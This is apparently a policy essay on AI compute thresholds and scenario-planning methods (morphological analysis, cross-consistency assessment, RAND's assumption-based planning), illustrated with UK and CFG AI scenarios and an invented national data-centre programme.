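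In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) replied that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for. They argue that regulators should use compute as a first filter to select models for closer tests, which then determine what a developer must do. Developers can estimate compute before training starts and calculate it with little effort, and cloud providers can verify it. Capability tests measure danger better, but nobody can run them before a model exists. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects compute as the basis for high-stakes decisions, such as whether a risky activity may go ahead.

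Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that new dangers will probably appear first in the most compute-intensive models. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that thresholds reward developers for using less compute, which speeds up the progress that makes thresholds obsolete. The extra incentive is probably small, since compute is already expensive enough that every developer wants to save it.

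Hooker's evidence is a strong argument against treating compute as a measure of danger. It is weaker against the EU's rule, which developers can contest and the Commission can revise. Her adjustable threshold would keep up with the frontier, but it would exempt older models from scrutiny even though they would be no safer.

Heim and Koessler's advice that regulators count only pretraining compute is out of date. They gave it because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, but a year later xAI was using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The EU and California include both, so compute used for reasoning training counts toward their thresholds.

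### How compute at the time of use weakens thresholds

Thresholds do miss the compute a model uses after release. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with almost 10^27:

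24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The smaller model is below the thresholds in both the EU and California, and a model trained with 10^27 FLOP is above both.

According to Ord, many techniques stop helping beyond some amount of inference, and raising that limit takes skilled research. OpenAI's o3 could already make use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Cost would also restrict such heavy use to a few important problems at first.

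Regulators could count inference compute toward the threshold, but then the same model could be above or below it depending on how someone used it. Ord also considers a lower threshold for models trained to reason, which would be easier to apply but would make the rules more complicated.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 tools that apply when people use a model, such as monitoring requests or verifying which model a company is running. Fifteen already have a commercial technical basis, but none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five, so the ratings are reasonable but rough.

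### Which tools work in three kinds of paradigm

| Tool | Training needs vast compute | Inference dominates | Little compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute thresholds | Work | Miss some capable systems | Fail |
| Tracking large data centres | Works | Works partly | Fails for training |
| Chip export controls | Work | Limit large-scale use | Limit the number of copies |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Work | Work, at a cost to privacy | Catch only large-scale use |
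| Capability tests | Work | Work if testers allow heavy inference | Depend on developers coming forward |
| Laws against harmful uses | Work | Work | Work, and matter most |

If training continues to need vast compute, regulators could raise their thresholds well above 10^26 FLOP and still cover every frontier model. A run of 10^29 FLOP would involve only a handful of companies, and chipmakers and power suppliers would know each of them. The companies' political influence would be a harder problem, since a government would depend for AI on the same companies it was trying to regulate. Laboratories would also have to protect their parameters closely, because a thief could avoid the cost of training.

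If most compute goes to inference, power shifts from those who train models to those who own data centres. Ord calculates that if each task needed a hundred times more inference, a new model could do only 1% as many tasks at once. He expects this to slow the model's effects and perhaps leave more room for smaller developers. Cloud providers could check customers who buy large amounts of inference. But developers can spread inference across sites more easily than training, so monitoring the largest data centres would reveal less.

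Ord also expects open-weight models to become less dangerous, because their users would have to pay for the inference. This holds for large-scale misuse but not for a single question. The hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. With 10,000 times as much compute, the answer would need 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about half an hour of one H100's full capacity, which someone seeking one dangerous design could easily afford.

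If a new method needs little compute, as in Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10^22 FLOP for a brain-like system, governments lose most of their early warning. That figure is a fifth of the EU's criterion for calling a model general-purpose and 1/5,000 of California's threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to learn that the model exists. Governments would have to rely on laws against harmful uses, on controls over other inputs such as synthetic DNA, and on defences. Pilz and colleagues suggest using leading models to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them, though they doubt that defence can keep up in biotechnology.

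Even if a university could run the system, a cloud company with a million chips could run far more copies of it, so a few companies might do most of the work with it.

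## Which combinations of assumptions are consistent

If a new method needed little compute, many developers could probably build advanced AI, unless one company kept the method secret. Scenario writers make judgements like this whenever they combine assumptions. They waste time on stories that contradict themselves if they keep too many combinations, but discarding too many may remove a scenario that would have exposed a weakness in a plan.

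### Comparing assumptions in pairs

The Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed general morphological analysis for studying problems with many parts that are hard to quantify. An analyst lists the main variables, gives each a few possible values, and treats every combination as a candidate. Tom Ritchey, formerly of the Swedish National Defence Research Agency, has used computers to apply the method to policy since the 1990s. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) describes a study of Sweden's bomb shelters that used ten variables, which gave more than 500,000 combinations.

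There are too many combinations to read one by one, so analysts use cross-consistency assessment. They check each pair of values from different variables and discard every combination containing two values that can't exist together. This saves work because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of pairs. Five variables with four values each give 1,024 combinations and 160 pairs, while nine give 262,144 combinations and 576 pairs.

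Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, separates three kinds of reason for excluding a pair:

- **Logical:** the two values contradict each other by definition. In the shelter study, building shelters only in the largest cities contradicted giving everyone shelters of the same quality.
- **Empirical:** the values conflict with what people know about the world. A study of disaster planning couldn't combine earthquakes with prevention, because nobody can yet prevent an earthquake.
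- **Normative:** the pair is possible but unwise or unethical. Swedish fire chiefs rejected a plan that gave specialised equipment for chemical accidents to crews without the training to use it.

Ritchey insists that groups make the logical and empirical judgements before the normative ones, so that their wishes don't affect their view of what could happen. Besides marking a pair as consistent or inconsistent, analysts can mark it as possible but unlikely, or as a "wild card" that new technology might make possible. They write down the reason for each judgement immediately, because groups soon forget why they excluded a pair.

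The comparison also exposes vague terms, since people who disagree about a pair often find they were using a word differently. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, estimates that the method can remove 90% or even 99% of the combinations in a typical problem. Scenarios about the distant future usually keep more combinations, because it is harder to rule them out with confidence.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

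GO-Science used this method to cut the 32 combinations of its five 2023 axes to a shortlist of 13. In a grid that small, excluding one pair of values removes eight combinations, so a few exclusions have a large effect. For example, if the five axes were placed in a row and the high end of each were incompatible with the high end of the next, those four exclusions would also leave 13 combinations. GO-Science's shortlist kept 41% of the combinations, far more than Ritchey considers typical, which is unsurprising for a small grid about an uncertain future.

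Experts then voted for five of the 13. The other eight had also passed the consistency test, so a future's absence from the published set doesn't mean GO-Science judged it impossible.

GO-Science also made a normative choice to leave out any largely benign scenario. Most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require government action, and the scenarios contain no new UK policy. Its 2026 set partly reversed this choice by adding Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

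The test didn't cover the link between compute requirements and control of AI, because that link was already built into the access axis. In 2023, "controlled access" meant both that large companies owned most AI and that AI needed a lot of compute, while "open access" meant more small developers and lower compute requirements. A method that needed little compute but was controlled by a few companies therefore fit none of the 32 combinations, and nobody had to decide whether it was plausible. The 2026 definition of the access axis no longer mentions compute requirements.

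CFG published some of the reasons for its exclusions, which makes them easier to check. Its nine parameters produce 144 pairs, and it examined some groups of three as well. Three of its exclusions show the different kinds of reason:

- It ruled out a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of everyone else, together with a US lead over China of less than a year, unless a multilateral agreement coordinated development. This looks logical, but only if the front-runner is American. A Chinese company that was a year ahead would satisfy both definitions as written.
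- It ruled out an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments without automated AI research, because AI would then probably not become urgent enough for national security. This is empirical and open to doubt, since governments also race against capabilities that they only fear. In the late 1950s, many American politicians wanted more missiles to close a Soviet lead that didn't exist.
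- It left out futures in which capable open-weight models spread and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It didn't consider these futures unlikely, but thought that stories about misuse would be more useful to policymakers. This exclusion is normative.

### A grid of 24 combinations

The same procedure works for the technical assumptions behind AI scenarios. The grid below covers the five years from 2028 to 2032 and has four variables:

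- **Technical state:** current methods keep scaling; they reach a plateau and nothing replaces them; or a new method that needs little compute takes over.
- **Compute:** installed AI compute keeps growing at least twofold a year, or a failure of funding or chip supply interrupts growth for three years or more.
- **Concentration:** only a handful of companies can build systems close to the best, or dozens can.
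- **Speed:** the best systems improve at least as fast as they did between 2024 and 2026, or more slowly.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations and 30 pairs. Four exclusions seem reasonable at first.

A plateau is logically inconsistent with fast progress, because a plateau means that the best systems barely improve. Excluding this pairing removes four combinations, leaving 20.

If current methods keep scaling but compute growth is interrupted, progress can't stay fast for five years. This exclusion rests on empirical evidence. Developers could move chips from serving customers to training for a while, and better algorithms would help, but the model by Whitfill and colleagues implies that capability growth slows in proportion to compute growth. The exclusion would fail if automated researchers could keep improving algorithms quickly on a fixed stock of chips. The exclusion removes two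 combinations, leaving 18.

If current methods keep scaling, dozens of companies can't stay close to the best, because frontier training costs too much. This exclusion is also empirical. It rules out four combinations, one of which the previous exclusion already removed, so 15 remain.

Finally, a planner might drop the two cases in which a few companies hold a new method and progress is slow, leaving 13. These cases are possible, but from outside they would look much like a plateau with a few dominant companies, and a workshop has time for only a limited number of scenarios. This exclusion is normative, and a planner who worried that the method might leak would keep both cases.

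| Technical state and compute | Few developers, fast | Few developers, slow | Many developers, fast | Many developers, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, sustained | Kept | Kept | Empirical | Empirical |
| Scaling, interrupted | Empirical | Kept | Empirical | Empirical |
| Plateau, sustained | Logical | Kept | Logical | Kept |
| Plateau, interrupted | Logical | Kept | Logical | Kept |
| New method, sustained | Kept | Normative | Kept | Kept |
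| New method, interrupted | Kept | Normative | Kept | Kept |

It is a coincidence that the UK shortlist also had 13 combinations.

Some of the consistent combinations look odd. For example, progress could be slow even if current methods kept scaling and compute kept growing, because developers might choose not to use their chips for larger training runs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back some training for a few weeks. A slowdown lasting years would probably require a serious accident or an international agreement. CFG's Diplomacy scenarios include a similar slowdown, in which a major AI incident in 2028 sharply slows the growth of training compute.

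Compute could also keep growing during a plateau, because companies might keep buying chips to run existing models for more customers. Five years of this would require strong demand, which wider adoption could create.

### Dropping a contested exclusion

The easiest exclusion to dispute is the one that rules out many developers when current methods keep scaling. GO-Science says the three-month lag of open-weight models matters for the race between developers but means "almost nothing" for adoption, so the exclusion would fail if "concentration" meant who can use nearly the best AI. The grid defines concentration as who can build such AI, which makes the exclusion stronger, but several open-weight developers may already be close enough to count.

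Dropping the exclusion raises the total from 13 combinations to 16. One of the three restored combinations has an interruption to compute, many developers and slow progress. It closely matches Open Frontier, so the exclusion would have removed one of the five scenarios that GO-Science published.

Open Frontier is plausible enough to keep. If chips are scarce, the leading companies can't extend their lead by training ever-larger models, and others can catch up by developing better algorithms. But the leaders would also own most of the existing chips, which would help them stay ahead, and it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

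The exclusion is better justified when compute keeps growing, because the leaders can keep extending their lead. Applying it only in that case removes two combinations instead of three and leaves 14.

### Does slow progress bring wider access?

In its 2026 evidence annex, GO-Science lists how each critical uncertainty is likely to relate to the others. It links lower capability to wider access, because slower progress may let open-weight models catch up with closed ones, and because even an unchanged lag of six months would matter less if the frontier were moving slowly. It warns that the link is "not guaranteed", since the gap has also narrowed during rapid progress. In a related entry, GO-Science says that other markets haven't become more diverse in this way.

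The scenarios follow the link more strictly than the warning suggests. Slow Burn and Open Frontier share the lowest capability score and score 3 and 5 on access, respectively. No scenario combines slow progress with a market that a few companies control, although the 2023 set included one, AI Disappoints, which scored 1 on access.

Events in Slow Burn could easily lead to that combination, because its 2028 market correction ruins many start-ups but spares the large technology companies. If larger models also stopped improving that year, smaller developers would have time to catch up but not the money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could pay for development out of their other businesses, buy failed rivals' data centres, and build AI into software that customers already use. They would also have less reason to publish their models' parameters.

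By 2032 the best systems would have barely changed, and four companies might supply most of the market. Open-weight models people had already downloaded would limit what those companies could charge, but organisations without engineers would struggle to maintain such models. Access could therefore narrow even though the technology had stalled.

If a planner treated the link as a rule, they would exclude every combination that pairs slow progress with few developers. This would remove four of the 14 remaining combinations, including this scenario.

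### Does slow progress prevent nationalisation?

CFG doesn't expect governments to nationalise leading AI laboratories, even in a soft form, if capability progress slows, because they won't feel enough urgency. Adding nationalisation as a fifth variable would double the 14 combinations to 28. Nine of the 14 have slow progress, so ruling out nationalisation in those cases would remove nine of the 28.

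The argument assumes that governments would take over a laboratory to win a race, but they might also do so to stop it from closing. In 1971 a British government that had promised not to rescue failing companies nationalised Rolls-Royce, which had gone bankrupt developing a new jet engine. The armed forces and airlines depended on its engines. An AI laboratory could be in the same position after a plateau and an investment bust. If it couldn't pay for the computing power it had ordered, and hospitals and intelligence agencies relied on its models, a government might take it over rather than let it shut down suddenly.

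If a war cut off the supply of new AI chips, governments might also take control of data centres to decide who could use the remaining compute, even if models had stopped improving.

The claim is also hard to apply to China. GO-Science describes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot as "effectively public-private partnerships". If that counts as soft nationalisation, it has already happened, and a slowdown wouldn't necessarily reverse it. CFG's expectation still seems reasonable for healthy American companies. A planner could mark the combination of a slowdown and soft nationalisation as unlikely for them, without excluding it from every slowdown scenario.

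### When a correlation becomes a rule

Scenario writers can keep incoherent combinations, or they can wrongly exclude possible ones because two things have gone together so far. The GO-Science table also links higher capability to narrower access, on the grounds that rapid progress would probably come from leading companies with vast amounts of data and compute. That reasoning fits the current paradigm well, but it wouldn't apply to a method that a university could afford.

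If a planner turned both links into rules, so that slow progress always meant many developers and fast progress always meant few, only eight of the 14 combinations would remain. In all eight, the speed of progress would determine how concentrated development was, so the grid would lose one of its variables. The rules would also remove both combinations in which many developers make fast progress with a cheap new method. In those futures, governments would have the most trouble finding out who was building dangerous systems.

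The UK scenarios have moved in this direction. The 2023 GO-Science set included Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which developers release highly capable open-source models. The 2026 set merged it into Take-Off, where the United States controls access to the leading systems. AI 'Wild West' became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1. No scenario in the new set combines advanced AI with wide access, and the widest access occurs only in a scenario with the lowest capability. GO-Science says it made these changes because the two advanced scenarios overlapped and it wanted to show a slowdown, so it may not have treated the link between high capability and restricted access as a rule.

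According to Ritchey, analysts often mistakenly exclude possible combinations from the grid by adding a direct constraint between two variables that are related only because each depends on something else. He therefore recommends checking whether the connection between each pair of variables is direct. Speed and concentration fail this test because their relationship depends largely on how much compute the leading method needs.

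Compute and speed fail it too. Interrupted compute rules out fast progress only if current methods are still in use, so excluding the pair would also remove two combinations in which a new method makes fast progress on existing chips. The accurate exclusion involves three values, so a table of pairs can't represent it. A planner can solve this by merging technical state and compute into one variable with six values, as in the rows of the grid above. Checking every group of three values is rarely practical. CFG's nine parameters have 672 such groups, more than the 512 full combinations.

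Numerical assumptions can also rule out combinations. CFG projects that the largest training runs initially grow 2.5-fold a year in its Plateau scenarios and 3.5-fold in its Take-off scenarios, and that growth fades fastest in Plateau. Although CFG says that capability and compute aren't directly correlated, compute grows fastest in its fastest scenarios and slowest in its slowest. None of its scenarios combines a plateau with training runs that keep growing quickly, even though CFG notes that scaling laws are "empirical observations, not natural laws".

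Writing down the condition behind each exclusion shows how far it applies. The combination of many developers and sustained scaling is excluded because of the cost of frontier training, so a planner should recheck that exclusion if the cost falls sharply or the scenario extends to 2040. The combination of fast progress and a plateau is excluded by definition, so that exclusion never needs rechecking.

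## Finding and testing the technical assumptions in a plan

A planner can only test a plan against scenarios after working out which beliefs about the future it depends on. Researchers at RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, developed assumption-based planning to identify these beliefs. Planners using this method start with a finished plan and work out what its authors must believe for it to make sense.

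### The method and its first use

In the late 1980s the US Army was working out how it would fight up to 30 years ahead, in an exercise called Army 21. Its planners extrapolated trends to a most likely future and planned for that. When the Soviet bloc collapsed, no single future was likely enough to justify a plan, as Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, argued. Their alternative has five steps, given here in the wording that James Dewar later used in a book on the method:

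1. List the assumptions, meaning the claims about the future that underlie the plan.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. It is vulnerable if a plausible event could overturn it before the plan ends.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming less safe.
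4. Design shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true.
5. Design hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) explains the last two steps with a dinner date. Having an unreliable car repaired before the date is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car if the first one breaks down is a hedging action.

For Army 21, the RAND team read the Army's draft fighting concept, interviewed the officers who wrote it, and agreed with them on 23 assumptions. The officers had stated 15 of these and left eight implicit. To find out what might change, the team told 16 colleagues to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. The colleagues could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's job had become. Their questions showed which changes they thought mattered most.

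Four assumptions proved vulnerable, including the assumption that American long-range weapons would work. A workshop then imagined a world in which other countries had learned to counter those weapons. The signposts were demonstrations of the relevant technology, and the main shaping action was research on countermeasures. Dewar reports that the Army changed a proposed doctrine after his team pointed out that it similarly assumed the United States would keep its lead in such weapons.

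### An invented data centre

Suppose a government approves a ten-year programme in January 2027. It will build one 200-megawatt campus, open it in January 2029 with about $4 billion of AI chips, and replace them all in 2033 for a similar sum. The campus would hold about 140,000 chips if each cost as much and drew as much power as an H100. Researchers will train a national language model there every two years. Companies will rent 30% of the chips at $2 an hour each, and this income should cover running costs of $400 million a year.

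Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for sentences that describe a choice. Readers can infer a belief about future wars from "We will stress offensive operations", but little from "We will produce the highest quality soldiers", because no army would choose the opposite. Similarly, they can infer planners' assumptions from a decision to build a single campus, but not from a promise of a world-class data centre.

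| Choice in the plan | Premise behind it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Open in January 2029 | Chips and power arrive on time | Memory shortage, slow grid work, blockade of Taiwan |
| Charge $2 an hour | Tenants keep paying that price | Newer chips undercut old ones, or a bust leaves chips idle |
| Replace the chips in 2033 | Larger training runs still produce better models | Returns to scaling collapse |
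| Design the halls for one kind of chip | The leading recipe still needs that kind | A new method suits other hardware or needs little compute |
| Build one campus | Training stays centralised | Developers learn to split runs between small sites |
| Train national models | A national model is worth using | Free open-weight models are better |

The plan would probably state only the first two premises. The last is the easiest to overlook because it is the reason for the programme. After renting out 30% of its chips, the campus would have 140 megawatts for training. A frontier run on Epoch AI's trend line would need about 2.9 gigawatts in 2029, 20 times as much. A national model could still be worth having if it handled the country's language better or kept sensitive data at home, but the planners would need to choose one of these aims and design the programme around it.

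Some assumptions need no further work because they are not both load-bearing and vulnerable. The plan relies on the campus needing electricity, but that will always be true. Nvidia could lose its position as the largest designer of AI chips by 2033, but the government could then buy similar chips from another company.

### Triggers and actions

The triggers below are illustrative. A real programme would first need to measure normal variation, so that a bad quarter didn't cause a false alarm.

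| Premise | Signpost and trigger | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power arrive on time | Grid connection slips by 6 months, or chip delivery times exceed 12 months | Pay deposits on chips and transformers in 2027 | Buy an option on foreign cloud capacity for 2029–2030 |
| Tenants keep paying $2 an hour | Market rent for the same chip stays below $1.50 for a quarter | Sign tenants to five-year contracts before construction | Set aside two years' running costs |
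| Larger runs produce better models | Best score on Epoch AI's index rises by less than 5 points in a year | Fund research on training methods that use large runs better | Make the 2033 purchase an option instead of a commitment |
| The recipe still needs this kind of chip | Other kinds reach 15% of AI chip sales, or a system matches the leaders with 1% of their training compute | Pay for software that runs new methods on existing chips | Install power and cooling that can serve other hardware |
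| Training stays centralised | Developers train three leading models in a year across sites at least 100 km apart | Fund research on splitting runs, to hasten the change | Build in four 50-megawatt phases, with the right to cancel the last two |
| A national model is worth using | An open-weight model beats it by 5 percentage points on a national-language test within 6 months of release | Collect better text in the national language | Keep a team that can adapt open-weight models |

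The shaping action for centralised training is meant to make that assumption less likely to hold. Dewar and colleagues allow this when planners would prefer the world in which an assumption fails. The government might prefer that world here, because if developers could easily split training runs across sites, it could use smaller sites that already have grid connections.

A signpost also has to be unambiguous and hard to fake. A chip supplier may exaggerate a shortage to get a larger deposit, so signed delivery dates are better evidence than forecasts. The index score is ambiguous because a shortage of compute could also slow its growth, so the government would need to know how much compute the leading laboratories had used.

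Some actions can wait. Dewar and colleagues ask whether a warning will come before an assumption fails and, if so, whether it will leave enough time to act. If no warning will come, they ask whether the action could still help after the failure. An action that can't wait belongs in the current plan.

The rental premise shows why a trigger needs this check. The rented chips provide about 368 million chip-hours a year if they are never idle:

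42,000 chips × 8,760 hours = 368 million chip-hours

$400 million ÷ 368 million = $1.09 an hour

Rent below $1.09 does not cover running costs. If rents fell in line with the recent 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, they would drop from $2 to $1.50 in about nine months and to $1.09 in about 18. If the government waited until rents had been below $1.50 for a full quarter, it would have less than seven months before they reached $1.09, and few tenants would then sign a long contract at the old price. The government should therefore sign long contracts before construction. A trigger above $1.50 would give more warning but also more false alarms.

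A new transmission line takes four to eight years, so the government can't wait for a signpost before ordering one. A blockade of Taiwan might come with almost no warning. But the government can wait until 2032 to decide on the 2033 purchase if it writes the purchase into the contract now as an option.

Hedging can also undermine shaping. Dewar and colleagues compare this to backing away from a wild animal to get a head start, which may provoke it to attack. If the government announced that it might cancel half its order, the chipmaker could move the order down the queue. The government could avoid this by paying for a cancellation right when it signs the contract.

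### When two premises fail together

Six premises can fail in 63 combinations (2^6 − 1). Dewar and colleagues recommend testing each failure separately, because examining every combination would paralyse the analysis. They make an exception for combinations that clearly need special attention.

The supply and rental premises are one such pair. They would often fail at different times, because a chip shortage raises rents and an investment bust makes chips easier to buy. But the government could order chips at the peak of a shortage, receive them two years late, and find that a bust had halved the rent. It would then have paid a high price for ageing chips that earned little. Deposits, the shaping action for supply, would increase this loss unless the contract let the government cancel late deliveries or pay less for them.

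### The UK's shock exercise

In its 2026 report, GO-Science offers a shorter way to test a plan. Policymakers consider three types of shock: a policy they expect to work might fail, a trend they expect to continue might stop, or an event they don't expect might happen. The report's example of a trend is that large technology companies will stay at or near the frontier. Policymakers then discuss whether the shock would make some scenarios more likely, how it would affect their sector, and what would make them more resilient.

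For the data centre, the question about trends would probably uncover the premise that larger training runs will keep producing better models. The same question could also have led someone to doubt the health department's baseline of high AI capability. The question about unexpected events would bring up the possibility of a blockade of Taiwan, and the one about policies might lead someone to ask whether planning reforms would speed up the grid connection.

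The exercise could easily miss the rental problem, because that premise can fail when a trend continues. If chips keep getting cheaper at the recent rate, the rent on the 2029 chips falls to about 60 cents after three years, and rental income falls to about $220 million a year. A group that considered only a halt in chip progress would conclude that the old chips had become more valuable.

The shock exercise may also miss the premise that a national model is worth using, because that is a judgement about the programme's purpose, not a policy, trend or event. Users start with expectations they already know they have, while Dewar's method makes them work backwards from the plan's choices. GO-Science tells users to decide what they would monitor, but the exercise doesn't ask for a trigger or a date for each expectation.

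The UK exercise also has advantages, since a team can use it before it has a plan and can consider changes that would help as well as harm. Dewar's method needs a plan that already reflects hard choices. When RAND tried it on a list of everything the Army would buy if cost didn't matter, the assumptions were too general to be useful. Force XXI, the Army's plan for the twenty-first century, was incomplete, so Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) had to add a step to the method, first connecting the plan's assumptions to its recommended actions. A department could combine the two approaches by listing the premises behind its plan and using the shock questions to challenge each one.

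### Limits and evidence

People can't list an assumption they don't notice. Dewar recommends showing outsiders the list and telling them it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of, because a newcomer may then point out an obvious omission. For the data centre, the outsiders should include someone who lends to data-centre builders and a researcher whose methods need few chips. Even wide consultation can leave gaps, as in the UK's 2023 scenarios, which drew on many experts but gave little attention to the compute needed to run models after training.

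Planners can also find an important assumption too late. In late 2000 Dewar and his colleagues told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to depend on the economic boom continuing. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished considering one.

Organisations may also not want to know whether their assumptions hold. Michael Fitzsimmons's monograph on scenario planning at the Pentagon describes how the department's bureaucracy can undermine an apparently simple exercise. A minister who has promised to open the data centre in 2029 may resist publishing a trigger that could show the promise failing. Dewar and colleagues suggest that planners review such suppressed assumptions in private if necessary. This is better than ignoring them, but it leaves Parliament and the public unable to check the plan.

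The evidence that assumption-based planning improves decisions is thin and comes mostly from the method's developers. Dewar reports uses by all four main US armed services, at least two foreign militaries, a water district and a Fortune 100 company, and says that a typical application finds one or two hidden assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable. *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies* (Aaron, Trujillo and colleagues, 2008) explored whether the method could improve debate about rival strategies. Widespread use suggests planners find the method helpful, but doesn't show that their plans turned out better. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that following a single plan over time can't prove the method works unless a competing plan runs alongside it.

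Shell's experience gives hedging some support. According to Peter Schwartz, whose account Dewar and colleagues cite, Shell's planners prepared for a fall in oil prices by cutting the cost of a North Sea gas platform and declining to buy other oil companies at high prices. After prices fell, Shell bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. However, Shell was using its own scenarios, and a success chosen afterwards is weak evidence of how often hedging works.

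A fairer test would give two teams the same old plan, let only one use the method, and see which team identified more of the problems that later occurred. Until there is better evidence, a planner can judge each action by its cost. A modest fee to keep the $4 billion purchase in 2033 optional is easy to justify, but building a second campus in case the first is late would need much stronger evidence.
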